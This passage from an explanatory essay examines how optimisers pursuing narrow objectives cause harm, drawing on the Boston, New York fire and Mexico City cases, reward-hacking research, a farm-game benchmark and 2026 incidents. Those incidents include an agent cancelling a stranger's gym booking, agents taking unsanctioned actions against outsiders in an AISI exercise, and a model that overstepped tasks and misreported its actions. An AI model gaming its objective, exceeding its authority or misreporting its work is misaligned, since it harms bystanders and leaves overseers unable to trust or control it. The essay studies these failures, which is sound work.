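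The merging task used one of nine faulty objectives that the researchers tried across four simulations. Besides traffic, the simulations covered Covid-19 restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. The table shows how the results changed as the networks grew.

| Simulation | Kind of fault | Faulty objective | Did the true goal suffer? | Was there a sudden shift? |
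|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Stand-in | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Weights | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Covid-19 | Stand-in | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
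| Riverraid | Weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Stand-in | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Stand-in | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine objectives led to worse results on the true goal. That count depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true goal, though the three traffic failures are harder to dispute than the insulin one. In the insulin case, the larger networks did lower the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers counted this as a failure because they judged it from the standpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have.

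In four of the five cases, the harm came from an abrupt change in behaviour once the network passed a certain size. Such a change would be easy to miss in testing.

A city that tested a small controller would see cars merging normally and have no warning that a more capable version with the same objective would block the ramp.

Finer control, like a larger neural network, can make an optimiser stronger. In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size and varied how precisely it could control the car by rounding each acceleration to a coarser or finer step. With finer control, the score on the faulty objective stayed about the same but the true result got worse, although engineers would normally expect more precise control to be an improvement.

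A bad proxy can be strongly correlated with the true goal, so a city can't rely on checking the correlation to catch one. The check would have worked in the merging task, where the two were negatively correlated, but that was the only such case in the four simulations. Elsewhere the correlation was mostly strong and positive, both early in training and at the end, and the true goal still suffered in several of the tests. Years of data in which speed and commute times improve together are therefore weak evidence about plans that nobody has tried yet.

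The researchers also tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector on how often it rated a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. When average speed replaced commute time in the merging task, the three main detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each fell below 60% on at least one task.

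These results are from 2022 and come from small networks. The trusted network in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units, and every controller learned only from its score. An agent built on a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what drivers want, so it may behave differently. A later experiment prevented the ramp blocking by keeping the controller close to an established way of driving, which may be a remedy. The 2022 results still show that a controller can find a plan like this without much intelligence or authority.

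### What happens to the things an objective omits

A mathematical result suggests that we should expect such failures from a strong enough optimiser. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of L attributes, each of which people want more of. The machine's objective counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute can't fall below a certain minimum.

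The important assumption is that resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write this as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C rises whenever any attribute rises. Lowering one attribute therefore frees resources to raise others.

Their first theorem is that if the machine keeps improving its score and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the score omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. The machine could reduce it a little without lowering its score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count. The score would rise, so this could not have been the final state.

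The invented city fits this pattern because low delay and completed trips compete for road capacity, and the objective that left out completed trips scored highest when there were no trips.

The theorem doesn't imply that the machine does harm from the start. Suppose a city has two attributes, smooth traffic and access to the city, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the two attributes. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar budget for an example with four attributes.) The city starts with 2 units of smooth traffic and about 9.8 of access, for a total of 11.8. A planner that counts only smooth traffic at first raises the total, which peaks at 14.1 when both attributes are at about 7.1. It then keeps increasing smooth traffic to 10, which reduces access to zero and the total to 10. The total rises during well over half of the increase in smooth traffic,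 and anyone who checked in that period would have found that the city was getting better.

Under the second theorem, the machine will eventually push overall value down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective in the paper's model if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. The tenth minute saved on a commute is worth less than the first, while each further trip that people give up tends to matter more to them than the last.

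Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a machine that can give up any one thing to get more of any other, and that never stops optimising. A real city differs from this in several ways, some of them reassuring.

The planner can't affect many of the attributes its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the objective values the others correctly, every gain in the score is a real gain. Signal timing has almost no effect on household bills or hospital wards, for example, though it does affect pedestrians waiting to cross. Other omitted attributes don't trade off against the objective. Traffic lights need electricity, so a planner has a reason to keep the power on at junctions even if its objective doesn't include power.

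Cities also waste resources. A badly timed signal gives green to an empty road, and fixing it helps some drivers without hurting anyone. At Wujiaochang in Shanghai, both cyclists and drivers seem to have gained from the agent's plan. This is consistent with the theorem, because the planner would start making trade-offs once the waste was gone, but a city may never reach that point. The system in Beijing's Haidian district can add at most 15 seconds of green, so it stops long before the theorem's final state.

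The objective may also stop rewarding further harm, whereas the theorems apply only to objectives that always reward more of whatever they count. In the simple queue model, for example, delay reaches zero while most trips remain, and removing more trips can't reduce it further. If a rule guarantees every side street some green time, the harm to drivers there is limited, so the second theorem's unbounded loss doesn't arise.

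People can also change the objective while the machine runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement, but only under three further conditions. First, the machine must not destroy anything without using it to improve its score. Second, the objective must at each stage include the attributes that currently matter most to people relative to the resources those attributes use. Third, the machine must change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Without the first condition, switching the machine off at once gives the best worst-case guarantee.

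For the three invented plans, the condition about speed matters most. If a new signal plan lengthens the wait on a side street by ten seconds, residents can complain and engineers can add the street to the objective within a few weeks. But a power cut could kill a patient on a home ventilator on the first evening.

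## Three real plans chosen on narrow measures

In December 2017, Boston's public schools announced new start times chosen with the help of an optimiser, and withdrew them about two weeks later. The times were for the following school year, so families could object before anything changed. In the 1970s, New York's fire department used models of response time to help decide which fire companies to close, and people still argue about whether the closures contributed to the fires in the Bronx. In 1989, Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars one weekday a week, but many of them seem to have kept driving every day.

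### Boston's school start times

Boston spends over 10% of its $1 billion schools budget on transport. The district staggers school start times at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Most of these times date from 1990. That year's policy was meant to rotate schools through the three slots every five years, but the district never enforced it, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019).

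Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began with the bus routes alone. Their program draws up several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that the district as a whole can reuse as many buses as possible. The program needed 530 buses where the manual plan had needed 650. The district cautiously took only 50 off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. (A Kentucky district that cut its routes from 730 to 600 with an AI company's help had a much worse time, according to *AI bus route fail* (2023).)

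The researchers then let the program change the start times as well. With 125 schools, there are far too many combinations to check them all, so the program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until the schedule stops improving. It scores each schedule on a weighted average of several goals, with weights that reflect the district's priorities. When the researchers scored schedules only on the number of buses, they found one that needed only 450.

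After a public consultation that began in 2016, the district had four main goals: to have more high-school pupils start after 8 a.m., to have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4 p.m., to give priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and to save money on buses that it could spend in classrooms. The first goal reflects medical evidence that early starts deprive teenagers of sleep. The district also wanted to pursue these goals fairly.

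The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between the goals, and the district chose a schedule that met those goals very well. It would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that it would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms.

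The schedule would also have changed the start times of 84% of the schools. Some younger children would have started at 7:15 a.m. and finished at 1:15 p.m., according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the office of Michelle Wu, the city council president, counted 17 elementary schools facing a shift of two hours or more.

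The wording of the district's goals helps to explain this. A 1:15 finish satisfies "not after 4 p.m." just as well as a 3:30 finish. None of the four goals measured how far a school's hours would move, so the score did not count the disruption to families who had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours. The Boston writer Johannah Haney pointed out that one YMCA charged more than $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m. That is a third of the monthly income of a family of four at the poverty line, and care from 1:15 would cost more.

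The plan also seems to have failed some of the pupils it was supposed to put first. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic pupils, but parents at one such school, the Henderson, learned that it would open much earlier, according to WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017). One father there needed to reschedule his daughter's nurse. A parent complains in the Dorchester Reporter's *The algorithm method is a problem* that the district told its special-education parents' council about the policy only two days before the announcement.

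The Boston School Committee had voted unanimously for the change on 6 December. Boston Magazine reports that the committee adopted the schedule, but Bertsimas and colleagues say it approved a policy that future schedules should optimise the stated goals. If Bertsimas and colleagues are right, the members endorsed an objective, which is much easier to agree on than a list of 125 start times.

Parents found the problem as soon as they saw the list. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and about 200 opponents came to a committee meeting. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

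The researchers defend their work on two grounds. First, the city chose the goals that the program weighed, and could turn the parents' "legitimate concerns" into further goals and run the program again. Second, the old schedule was itself unfair. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78), and poorer high-school pupils were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates in the district's survey on start times, so a city that follows the loudest complaints may well favour better-off families.

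The second argument changed the mind of Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018), he writes that the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all the parents were white, although white families make up only about 15% of the school system. Ito now thinks the new schedule was better for most people.

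The photograph is weak evidence about who would have lost most. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because parents of colour are more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. The district's own analysis found that the time changes didn't correlate with race or income. But a two-hour change is much harder for a cleaner on fixed shifts than for a manager who can work from home, so even evenly spread changes would harm some families more than others. The old schedule was unfair, but the new one would still have hurt some of the poor families it was meant to help.

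A better schedule might have avoided much of this. Ito says the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases such as a 1:30 finish. Wu proposed that no school's start should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The program can assign a penalty to any start time at any school, so it could have followed both rules, though perhaps with more buses. Instead, Boston kept the old times, including the late finishes that many families disliked.

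The city also kept working with the researchers on its buses, according to K-12 Dive. Disruption mattered much more once the program could change start times, because a new start time can shift a family's whole day by hours, while rerouting a bus usually changes a child's morning by minutes.

### New York's fire companies

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for military research. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the project, which Kolesar worked on.

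The main measure of the department's performance was response time, a proxy for the deaths and damage that a quick response prevents. RAND's analysts built a computer simulation of the department because experiments on the real one would have been expensive or dangerous. They also timed fire engines across the city, over the objections of the firefighters' union. Their most useful result was a simple rule that the average distance a company travels to a fire is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies in the area, so four times as many companies halve the distance.

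This rule makes closures look least harmful where fire companies are closest together. Suppose two districts are the same size, but one has nine companies and the other has four. Closing one company raises the average distance by about 6% in the first district and about 15% in the second, so the first looks like the better place to cut. But it may have nine companies because it has so many fires. If five of them are usually out on other calls, only four are free to respond, and losing one raises the distance by about 15% there too.

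RAND knew about this problem. The inputs to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) include the number of alarms and the time companies spend on each. However, Green and Kolesar say that the most influential model was the simplest, one for siting firehouses. They also say that the big questions about numbers and locations could mostly be answered with simple models, which often left out chance. It is therefore hard to tell how much the department considered the overworked crews when it chose which companies to close.

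In November 1972, New York City's fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. It also changed its rules for how many companies to send to alarms in the busiest areas. It closed more companies in 1974 and 1975.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who obtained RAND's reports in 1973, blame these cuts for much of the destruction in the South Bronx and other poor districts. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, published by Verso Books, sets out their argument. According to Fire Engineering (2012), the Wallaces count 35 fire companies cut between 1972 and 1975, generally from areas with many fires. They also criticise a 1975 decision to reduce engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. That change would not show up in response times, because four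 firefighters arrive as quickly as five. The journalist Joe Flood makes a similar case in *The Fires*, whose publisher says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people.

These closures can't have started the crisis, though they could have made it worse. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first closure.

The most detailed defence comes from Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, who openly sides with John O'Hagan, the fire chief of the time. In *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, she counts ten companies opened and five closed in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. But by her own account, the city opened ten companies in 1967 and 1968 alone and made most of its changes in 1972, 1974 and 1975. Her totals combine the earlier expansion with the later cuts, so they are weak evidence of whether the cuts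 fell on the Bronx.

Wolfe has better evidence on deaths. Fires killed 310 civilians in New York in 1970, when the department had the most staff, and 245 in 1975, when it had nearly 3,000 fewer. She also cites a fire chief's estimate that 25 to 40% of fires in buildings were arson. These figures don't rule out serious damage from the cuts, since a slow response can let a small fire grow and leave a building uninhabitable even if everybody gets out.

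RAND's travel-time model treated the number of alarms as fixed. The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. If they are right, closing a fire company increased the work for those that remained, and the model would have underestimated the harm.

Wolfe says RAND was not in the room when the department made its decisions. That may be true, but RAND says the department based recent changes partly on RAND's analysis. In *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, Arthur Swersey, another member of the project, credits such models with closures that went ahead despite strong opposition. There is fairly good evidence that the models helped officials choose and justify closures, but much weaker evidence that the closures caused most of the destruction.

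Firefighters and residents objected at the time. Disputes over the closures reached federal court in 1972 and 1974, but the department still went ahead with cuts.

### Mexico City's driving ban

Mexico City's driving ban, Hoy No Circula, applies to most drivers on days set by the last digit of their number plate. Cars with plates ending in 5 or 6, for example, must stay off the road on Mondays. The city wanted cleaner air and hoped drivers would switch to public transport, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008).

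The ban keeps cars with two of the ten possible plate digits off the road each weekday. If it covered every car and nobody changed their habits, it would remove a fifth of car trips. In the invented city from earlier, that would cut peak traffic from 6,000 to 4,800 vehicles an hour and total delay by about 67%. But the ban applies to number plates, so a household can get around it by buying a second car with a different plate.

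Suppose 100 households each drive one car every weekday, making 500 car-days a week. The ban reduces this to 400. If 25 of the households buy a second car and use both cars on every permitted day, they add 100 car-days and the total returns to 500. If more than 25 do so, the ban increases traffic. Most families would probably use the second car less than that, but a household that uses it only on the banned day still drives as much as it did before the ban. Drivers who can't afford another car can take a taxi, which also adds to traffic.

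Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used frequent readings from the city's monitoring stations to estimate the ban's effect on air pollution. He found no evidence that the ban reduced any pollutant in any version of his analysis. Other data suggested that the ban had increased the total number of vehicles in circulation and changed their mix.

The air-quality result is disputed. *Evaluating Public Policies with High Frequency Data* reworks Davis's analysis and reports that reasonable changes of method can dramatically alter the conclusions, so we should be less confident that the ban had no effect on air quality. The growth in vehicles rests on separate evidence, and it is what one would expect if people still need to get to work on the days their car is banned.

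The city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, and Davis compared pollution at 29 stations before and after the change, according to Pacific Standard's *Driving Restrictions Haven't Cleared Mexico City's Air*. He again found little evidence of improvement. Airborne particles and ozone, the two pollutants that matter most for health, did not decrease. This second result strengthens the evidence that the ban doesn't work, although both results come from the same researcher.

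By the time of the first study, Bogotá, Santiago and São Paulo had copied the idea, and Beijing had adopted restrictions before the 2008 Olympics. Over 50 million people lived in cities that restricted driving by number plate, according to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*. The article instead recommends tighter emissions standards and stricter vehicle inspections, which would reduce pollution from a second car as well as the first.

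People would also adapt to the invented power cut. Families with enough money would buy generators and some employers would change their hours, so part of the lost traffic would return. If half of the 3,000 missing trips came back, total delay would rise from 47 vehicle-hours to about 360, still far below the 1,057 under the cordon charge. The power cut would cause less delay than the charge until about 86% of the missing trips had returned. People who couldn't afford a generator would still lose power every evening.

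### People made the decision in all three cities

The Boston case is the closest of the three to an AI planner, because a modern optimiser searched a huge number of schedules and produced one that officials adopted. Its objective included several sensible goals and was drawn up after public consultation, but still left out something that matters a great deal to people. The schedule never took effect, so the case doesn't show what would have happened to pupils' sleep or parents' jobs. An autonomous planner with the same goals and the power to set school hours could have imposed the 1:15 finishes before anyone read the list.

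New York's models were much simpler, and officials decided which closures to make. The case is better evidence of how a recommendation gains authority. Once a department judges itself on response time, an analysis that predicts response times will influence the decision even if the analysts don't make it. But a budget crisis, arson and a strong-willed chief were also factors, so the case can't show how much damage a planner would do by following the models alone.

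Mexico City's driving ban shows that a plan with a good aim can fail because of how people respond to it. It provides little evidence about optimisers, since it was a simple rule that officials made. But an AI planner trained on traffic data from before the ban would have had no examples of families buying cars to avoid it, and would probably have overestimated the benefit.

The three cities also differed in how easily people could see what was wrong. In Boston, each family could look up its own school's new hours, and the district backed down within weeks. In New York, residents could see which firehouse was closing but not how much would have burned if it had stayed open. In Mexico City, a household with a second car could still drive every day and had little reason to complain. Only pollution statistics showed that the air was no cleaner, and Davis published his analysis 19 years after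 the ban began.

Public opposition can stop good plans too. Swersey describes an analysis that found Trenton, New Jersey, could have better fire protection with fewer fire companies. The mayor dropped the plan under political pressure in an election year.

A planner that kept measuring the results might notice a failed ban much sooner than Mexico City did. Its next step would depend on its model of why the ban had failed. If it assumed the ban was too weak, it might extend the ban to another day, as the city did in 2008, and give more families a reason to buy a second car.

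## Whether today's AI agents heed effects nobody mentioned

The planner in the thought experiment has only an objective and a choice of plans. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text, including plenty about blackouts, hospitals and what people expect of a city government. If an engineer asks a chatbot how to reduce congestion, it will almost certainly suggest measures such as bus lanes and better signal timing, even if the engineer doesn't say that the power must stay on. The thought experiment may therefore describe an obsolete kind of machine, like the networks that left a car on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

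Much of this objection is right, and a current chatbot is very unlikely to recommend a blackout to someone who wants shorter commutes. But the objection is about what a model knows. Experiments and incidents from 2026 suggest that this is a poor guide to what the model does once it has a score to improve and the tools to improve it, which is what a city would be relying on.

### An agent that writes its own traffic controls

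The AI agent TrafficClaw (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is fairly close to the planner in the thought experiment, although it has run only in simulation. A single language model controls traffic lights, motorway speed limits, ramp meters, buses, the subway and taxis in a simulated New York. Most earlier systems controlled only one of these.

The agent plans half an hour of traffic in up to 20 steps. It looks up the available data and writes a program to analyse it, for example to find the junctions with the longest queues. It then writes a second program that sets new signal timings or bus schedules. The simulator runs the new settings and returns the results, and the agent can revise its code. At the end of a session it writes up to ten one-sentence lessons, which become part of its instructions for the next session.

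The language model writes a program to control the traffic lights and never operates them directly. In one published example, the program divides the green time at a junction according to the queues and gives every phase at least ten seconds, even a phase with no queue. It contains nothing about ambulances or schoolchildren. The model's information about people affects the traffic only if the model writes it into the code.

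Lai and colleagues trained the agent with a four-part reward. Three parts reward higher throughput (the number of vehicles the network serves), shorter average travel time and a larger gain over a conventional optimisation method. The fourth is a score out of ten that another language model assigns from the session record, with up to five points for how well the agent coordinated the different systems and up to five for the quality of its modelling.

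The throughput term improves on an objective that counts only delay, because the score now falls when people make fewer trips, but it might not be enough. Suppose each quantity in the invented city is measured as a fraction of its value when the planner does nothing. The power cut halves the number of trips, which lowers the score by 0.5, and shortens the average trip from 35 minutes to 21, which raises it by 0.4. On these two terms, the power cut scores 0.1 worse than doing nothing. If the gain over the conventional method is also measured in travel time, it adds another 0.4, and the power cut scores 0.3 better than doing nothing. If that gain is measured in throughput, the power cut scores 0.6 worse.

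TrafficClaw couldn't order a power cut, because it has no connection to the grid and its instructions allow it to change only the systems they list. This protection comes from its action space rather than the model's common sense.

The reward has no term for how long pedestrians wait to cross, for ambulances, or for which neighbourhoods bear the delay. Lai and colleagues list emergency response, accessibility and how travellers adapt over time as future work, and recommend human oversight for any real deployment. A filter that checks each proposed signal change could catch some of these omissions, but only those someone had thought of.

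TrafficClaw's ramp-metering result in Queens shows the kind of trade-off to expect. The agent cut the average travel time to 101 seconds, from 148 under the conventional method, but the average ramp queue grew from 11.5 to 14.2, the longest of the 14 methods compared. In Manhattan, both figures improved. Lai and colleagues measured the queue as well as travel time, but they had kept ramp metering out of the agent's training.

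Some evidence also supports the objection. One of the lessons in TrafficClaw's memory is to accept a reward 1 or 2% lower if a measure such as passengers' waiting time improves a lot. This looks like a sensible judgement about what matters, even though it lowers the score. But the simulator reports passengers' waiting time to the agent after every run, so this is hardly an effect that nobody mentioned. None of the printed lessons concerns anything the simulator doesn't measure.

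### Paying to avoid harm in a farm game

TrafficClaw's experiments measured performance, so they can't show whether an agent would give up some of its score to avoid a harm outside its task. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple farm game in which a language model drives two tractors to bring in as much corn as it can. A pasture between the barn and the corn contains rocks, hay bales and 18 animals, half of them farm animals such as pigs and half wild ones such as opossums.

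An autopilot steers the tractor and, when something blocks the way, stops and lets the model choose what to do. Driving over an animal or a hay bale uses no extra fuel, while swerving around it usually uses 2 extra units. The model can also leave the pasture, which uses much more. Each tractor starts with enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything (208 units in the published example). Driving over a rock uses 10 extra units and dents the tractor. Every model avoided almost all the rocks, which is good evidence that they could use the controls and account for fuel use.

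Brazilek and colleagues used two briefings, neither of which mentions animals. The first tells the model that its crew will be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, and lets the model decide what morality means. The second omits morality. Each model played 30 shifts under each briefing. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Briefing mentions morality | Briefing leaves it out |
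|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

(Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 99% of animals under the second briefing, but it did almost no reasoning in those runs.)

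Avoiding the animals required little sacrifice. GPT-5.6 Terra brought in more of its own corn than any other model while driving over only 3 animals in 712 encounters. When the briefing left out morality, the same model drove over every animal it met. Some models ran animals over even when the detour used no extra fuel.

The models' written reasoning shows that the difference didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Under the first briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would spend the fuel. Under the second briefing, in the same situation, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1 considered that "this might be part of the game where I'm supposed to avoid animals", then noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty and drove on.

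Stronger models don't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Reasoning before acting helped. With reasoning switched off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals even when the briefing mentioned morality, and GPT-5 mini's rate rose to 60.9%.

Brazilek and colleagues found that operating instructions can easily undo an obvious remedy, adding a line about morality to every agent's instructions. Their standard briefing included four bullet points about operating the tractor, none of which mentions animals. With these bullet points, Sonnet 5 drove over about 18% of animals, compared with 3% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over about 39%, compared with 4%. Gemini's rate stayed low when the researchers replaced the bullet points with text of the same length about topics such as the weather, so the length of the briefing wasn't the cause.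 No single bullet point explained the effect either. This is bad news for traffic control, where an agent's instructions would consist largely of operating rules about phases, cycle lengths and detectors.

The line about morality also had no clear effect on theft. The models could harvest a neighbour's corn, which was usually closer than their own by the second trip, and every model took some under both briefings. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the line worked for animals because the game stopped and presented each animal as a choice with a stated trade-off. A traffic planner that lengthens a red light gets no such prompt about the people waiting to cross.

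An important weakness of these results is that the pigs are not real, and several models remarked that they were playing a game. A model that drives over a simulated pig might behave quite differently with a real tractor. The briefings do tell the model to act as though the shift has real consequences, and the models that described the task as a game were no more likely to drive over the animals. Even so, the figures of 84 to 100% are probably a poor estimate of how often these models would do serious harm in the real world. The difference in results between the two briefings is more informative, since the game was equally unreal in both.

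In another version, the briefing listed the treatment of animals as something the crew would be scored on. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 then drove over fewer than 1% of them. This supports putting side effects into the score, for instance as a penalty, instead of relying on the model to infer them.

The farm game is easier than traffic planning in one respect, because it mentions the animal at the moment of decision. A planner considering a power cut has to identify the risk to a patient on a home ventilator without being prompted. An earlier benchmark from the same team comes closer to this by testing whether a model booking travel raises a concern about animals when nothing in the request points to it. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at raising the concern and the worst at paying to avoid the harm. An agent could therefore fail to identify an effect, or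 identify it and go ahead anyway, and a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

However, an agent that ignores harm to mice or opossums may still refuse to cut power to a hospital, because the harm from a blackout is much more obvious and developers put far more effort into training models not to hurt people than into training them to spare such animals.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

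An AI agent's actions affected people in a case that became public on 10 August 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, an Australian man named Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, a popular agent program, running on Anthropic's Claude model. He wanted a place in a popular morning class at his gym. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and booked him in months further ahead than the gym allowed.

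Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving up. The agent found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. When Andrew told it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't put the person back.

This is a very small version of the power cut, because the agent shortened a queue by removing someone from it. Andrew gained little, since removing one person could move him no higher than third.

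Accounts differ on what Andrew asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. NDTV reports that he asked whether he could reach the top of the list, and that the agent described the removal as part of testing what it could do. If NDTV is right, the agent treated a question as permission and tested the answer on a real person's booking. Either way, Andrew hadn't mentioned the other customers, and he wouldn't have needed to with a human assistant.

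Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The term overlaps heavily with reward hacking. This is one incident, known mainly from press reports of one user's experience, so it shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often.

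In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The same model had spared 99% of the animals in the farm game when its briefing mentioned morality. The most serious of the unsanctioned actions failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

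AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says it had not been clear until then that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as people want) needed such an instruction. The testers had in effect relied on the common-sense objection, but in 10 runs the agents did not leave outsiders alone.

The rate of 10 in 122 can't be carried over to an ordinary product, let alone a traffic system, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents believed the people and organisations were real.

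OpenAI met a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, and in late September it shelved the model's October release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, also said the model had become less likely to give up when a task got hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying after the permitted methods fail will turn to unpermitted ones more often. AISI also names persistence as one cause of its own incident.

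Neither report says how often Astra overstepped. OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it, which is somewhat reassuring. But an agent that misreports its actions would be especially hard to supervise in a control centre, where staff may have only the agent's account of why it changed, say, 200 junctions overnight.

### What a direct test would measure

No published test appears to have told a language model only to reduce congestion and given it a wide choice of actions. The evidence about traffic planners is therefore indirect, and comes from cases involving tractors, a gym and a security exercise.

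Such a test could use a simulated city like TrafficClaw's and let the model choose the cordon charge and the power cut as well as signal timings. The testers would tell the model to minimise total delay and say nothing else about what residents want. They would also ask the same model, in separate conversations, whether residents would accept each plan. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model says in all of 100 conversations that residents would reject the power cut, but orders it in 20 of 100 runs as an agent. The difference would measure how often the model acts against what it knows.

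The testers could also measure how much the model will give up to avoid the harm, as Brazilek and colleagues did by varying the fuel needed for a detour. Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. In the invented city, choosing the cordon charge over the power cut adds about 1,010 vehicle-hours of delay in each peak hour. Varying the number of trips that the power cut removes would change this figure and show whether the model would choose the power cut if avoiding it added enough delay.

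Several other conditions are worth varying. The simulator could report the number of homes without power or leave the model to consider outages unprompted. The model could recommend a plan for staff to approve or carry it out itself. Its instructions could include several pages about operating the signals, since four bullet points made such a difference on the farm. The testers should also compare the model before and after training on the delay score, because that training could weaken any restraint the model starts with. Brazilek and colleagues tested general-purpose models as their developers supply them, whereas Lai and colleagues trained theirs further on a traffic reward.

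The power cut would make a poor main test because it is so blatant that a model might well recognise it as a test, and a refusal would reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. Plans with less conspicuous victims would be more useful, since an agent that refuses to black out a city might still close a ramp that serves one poor neighbourhood, cancel the last bus, or take eight seconds off the pedestrian crossing outside a care home.

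## Hard limits on what the system may do

A city can set *hard limits* on an AI planner instead of relying on it to avoid side effects by itself. These are rules that the system may not break, even if breaking them would improve its results. Some restrict the system's actions, such as which devices it can control and how far it can change their settings. Others restrict outcomes, such as how many people give up their trips or how long an ambulance waits at a red light.

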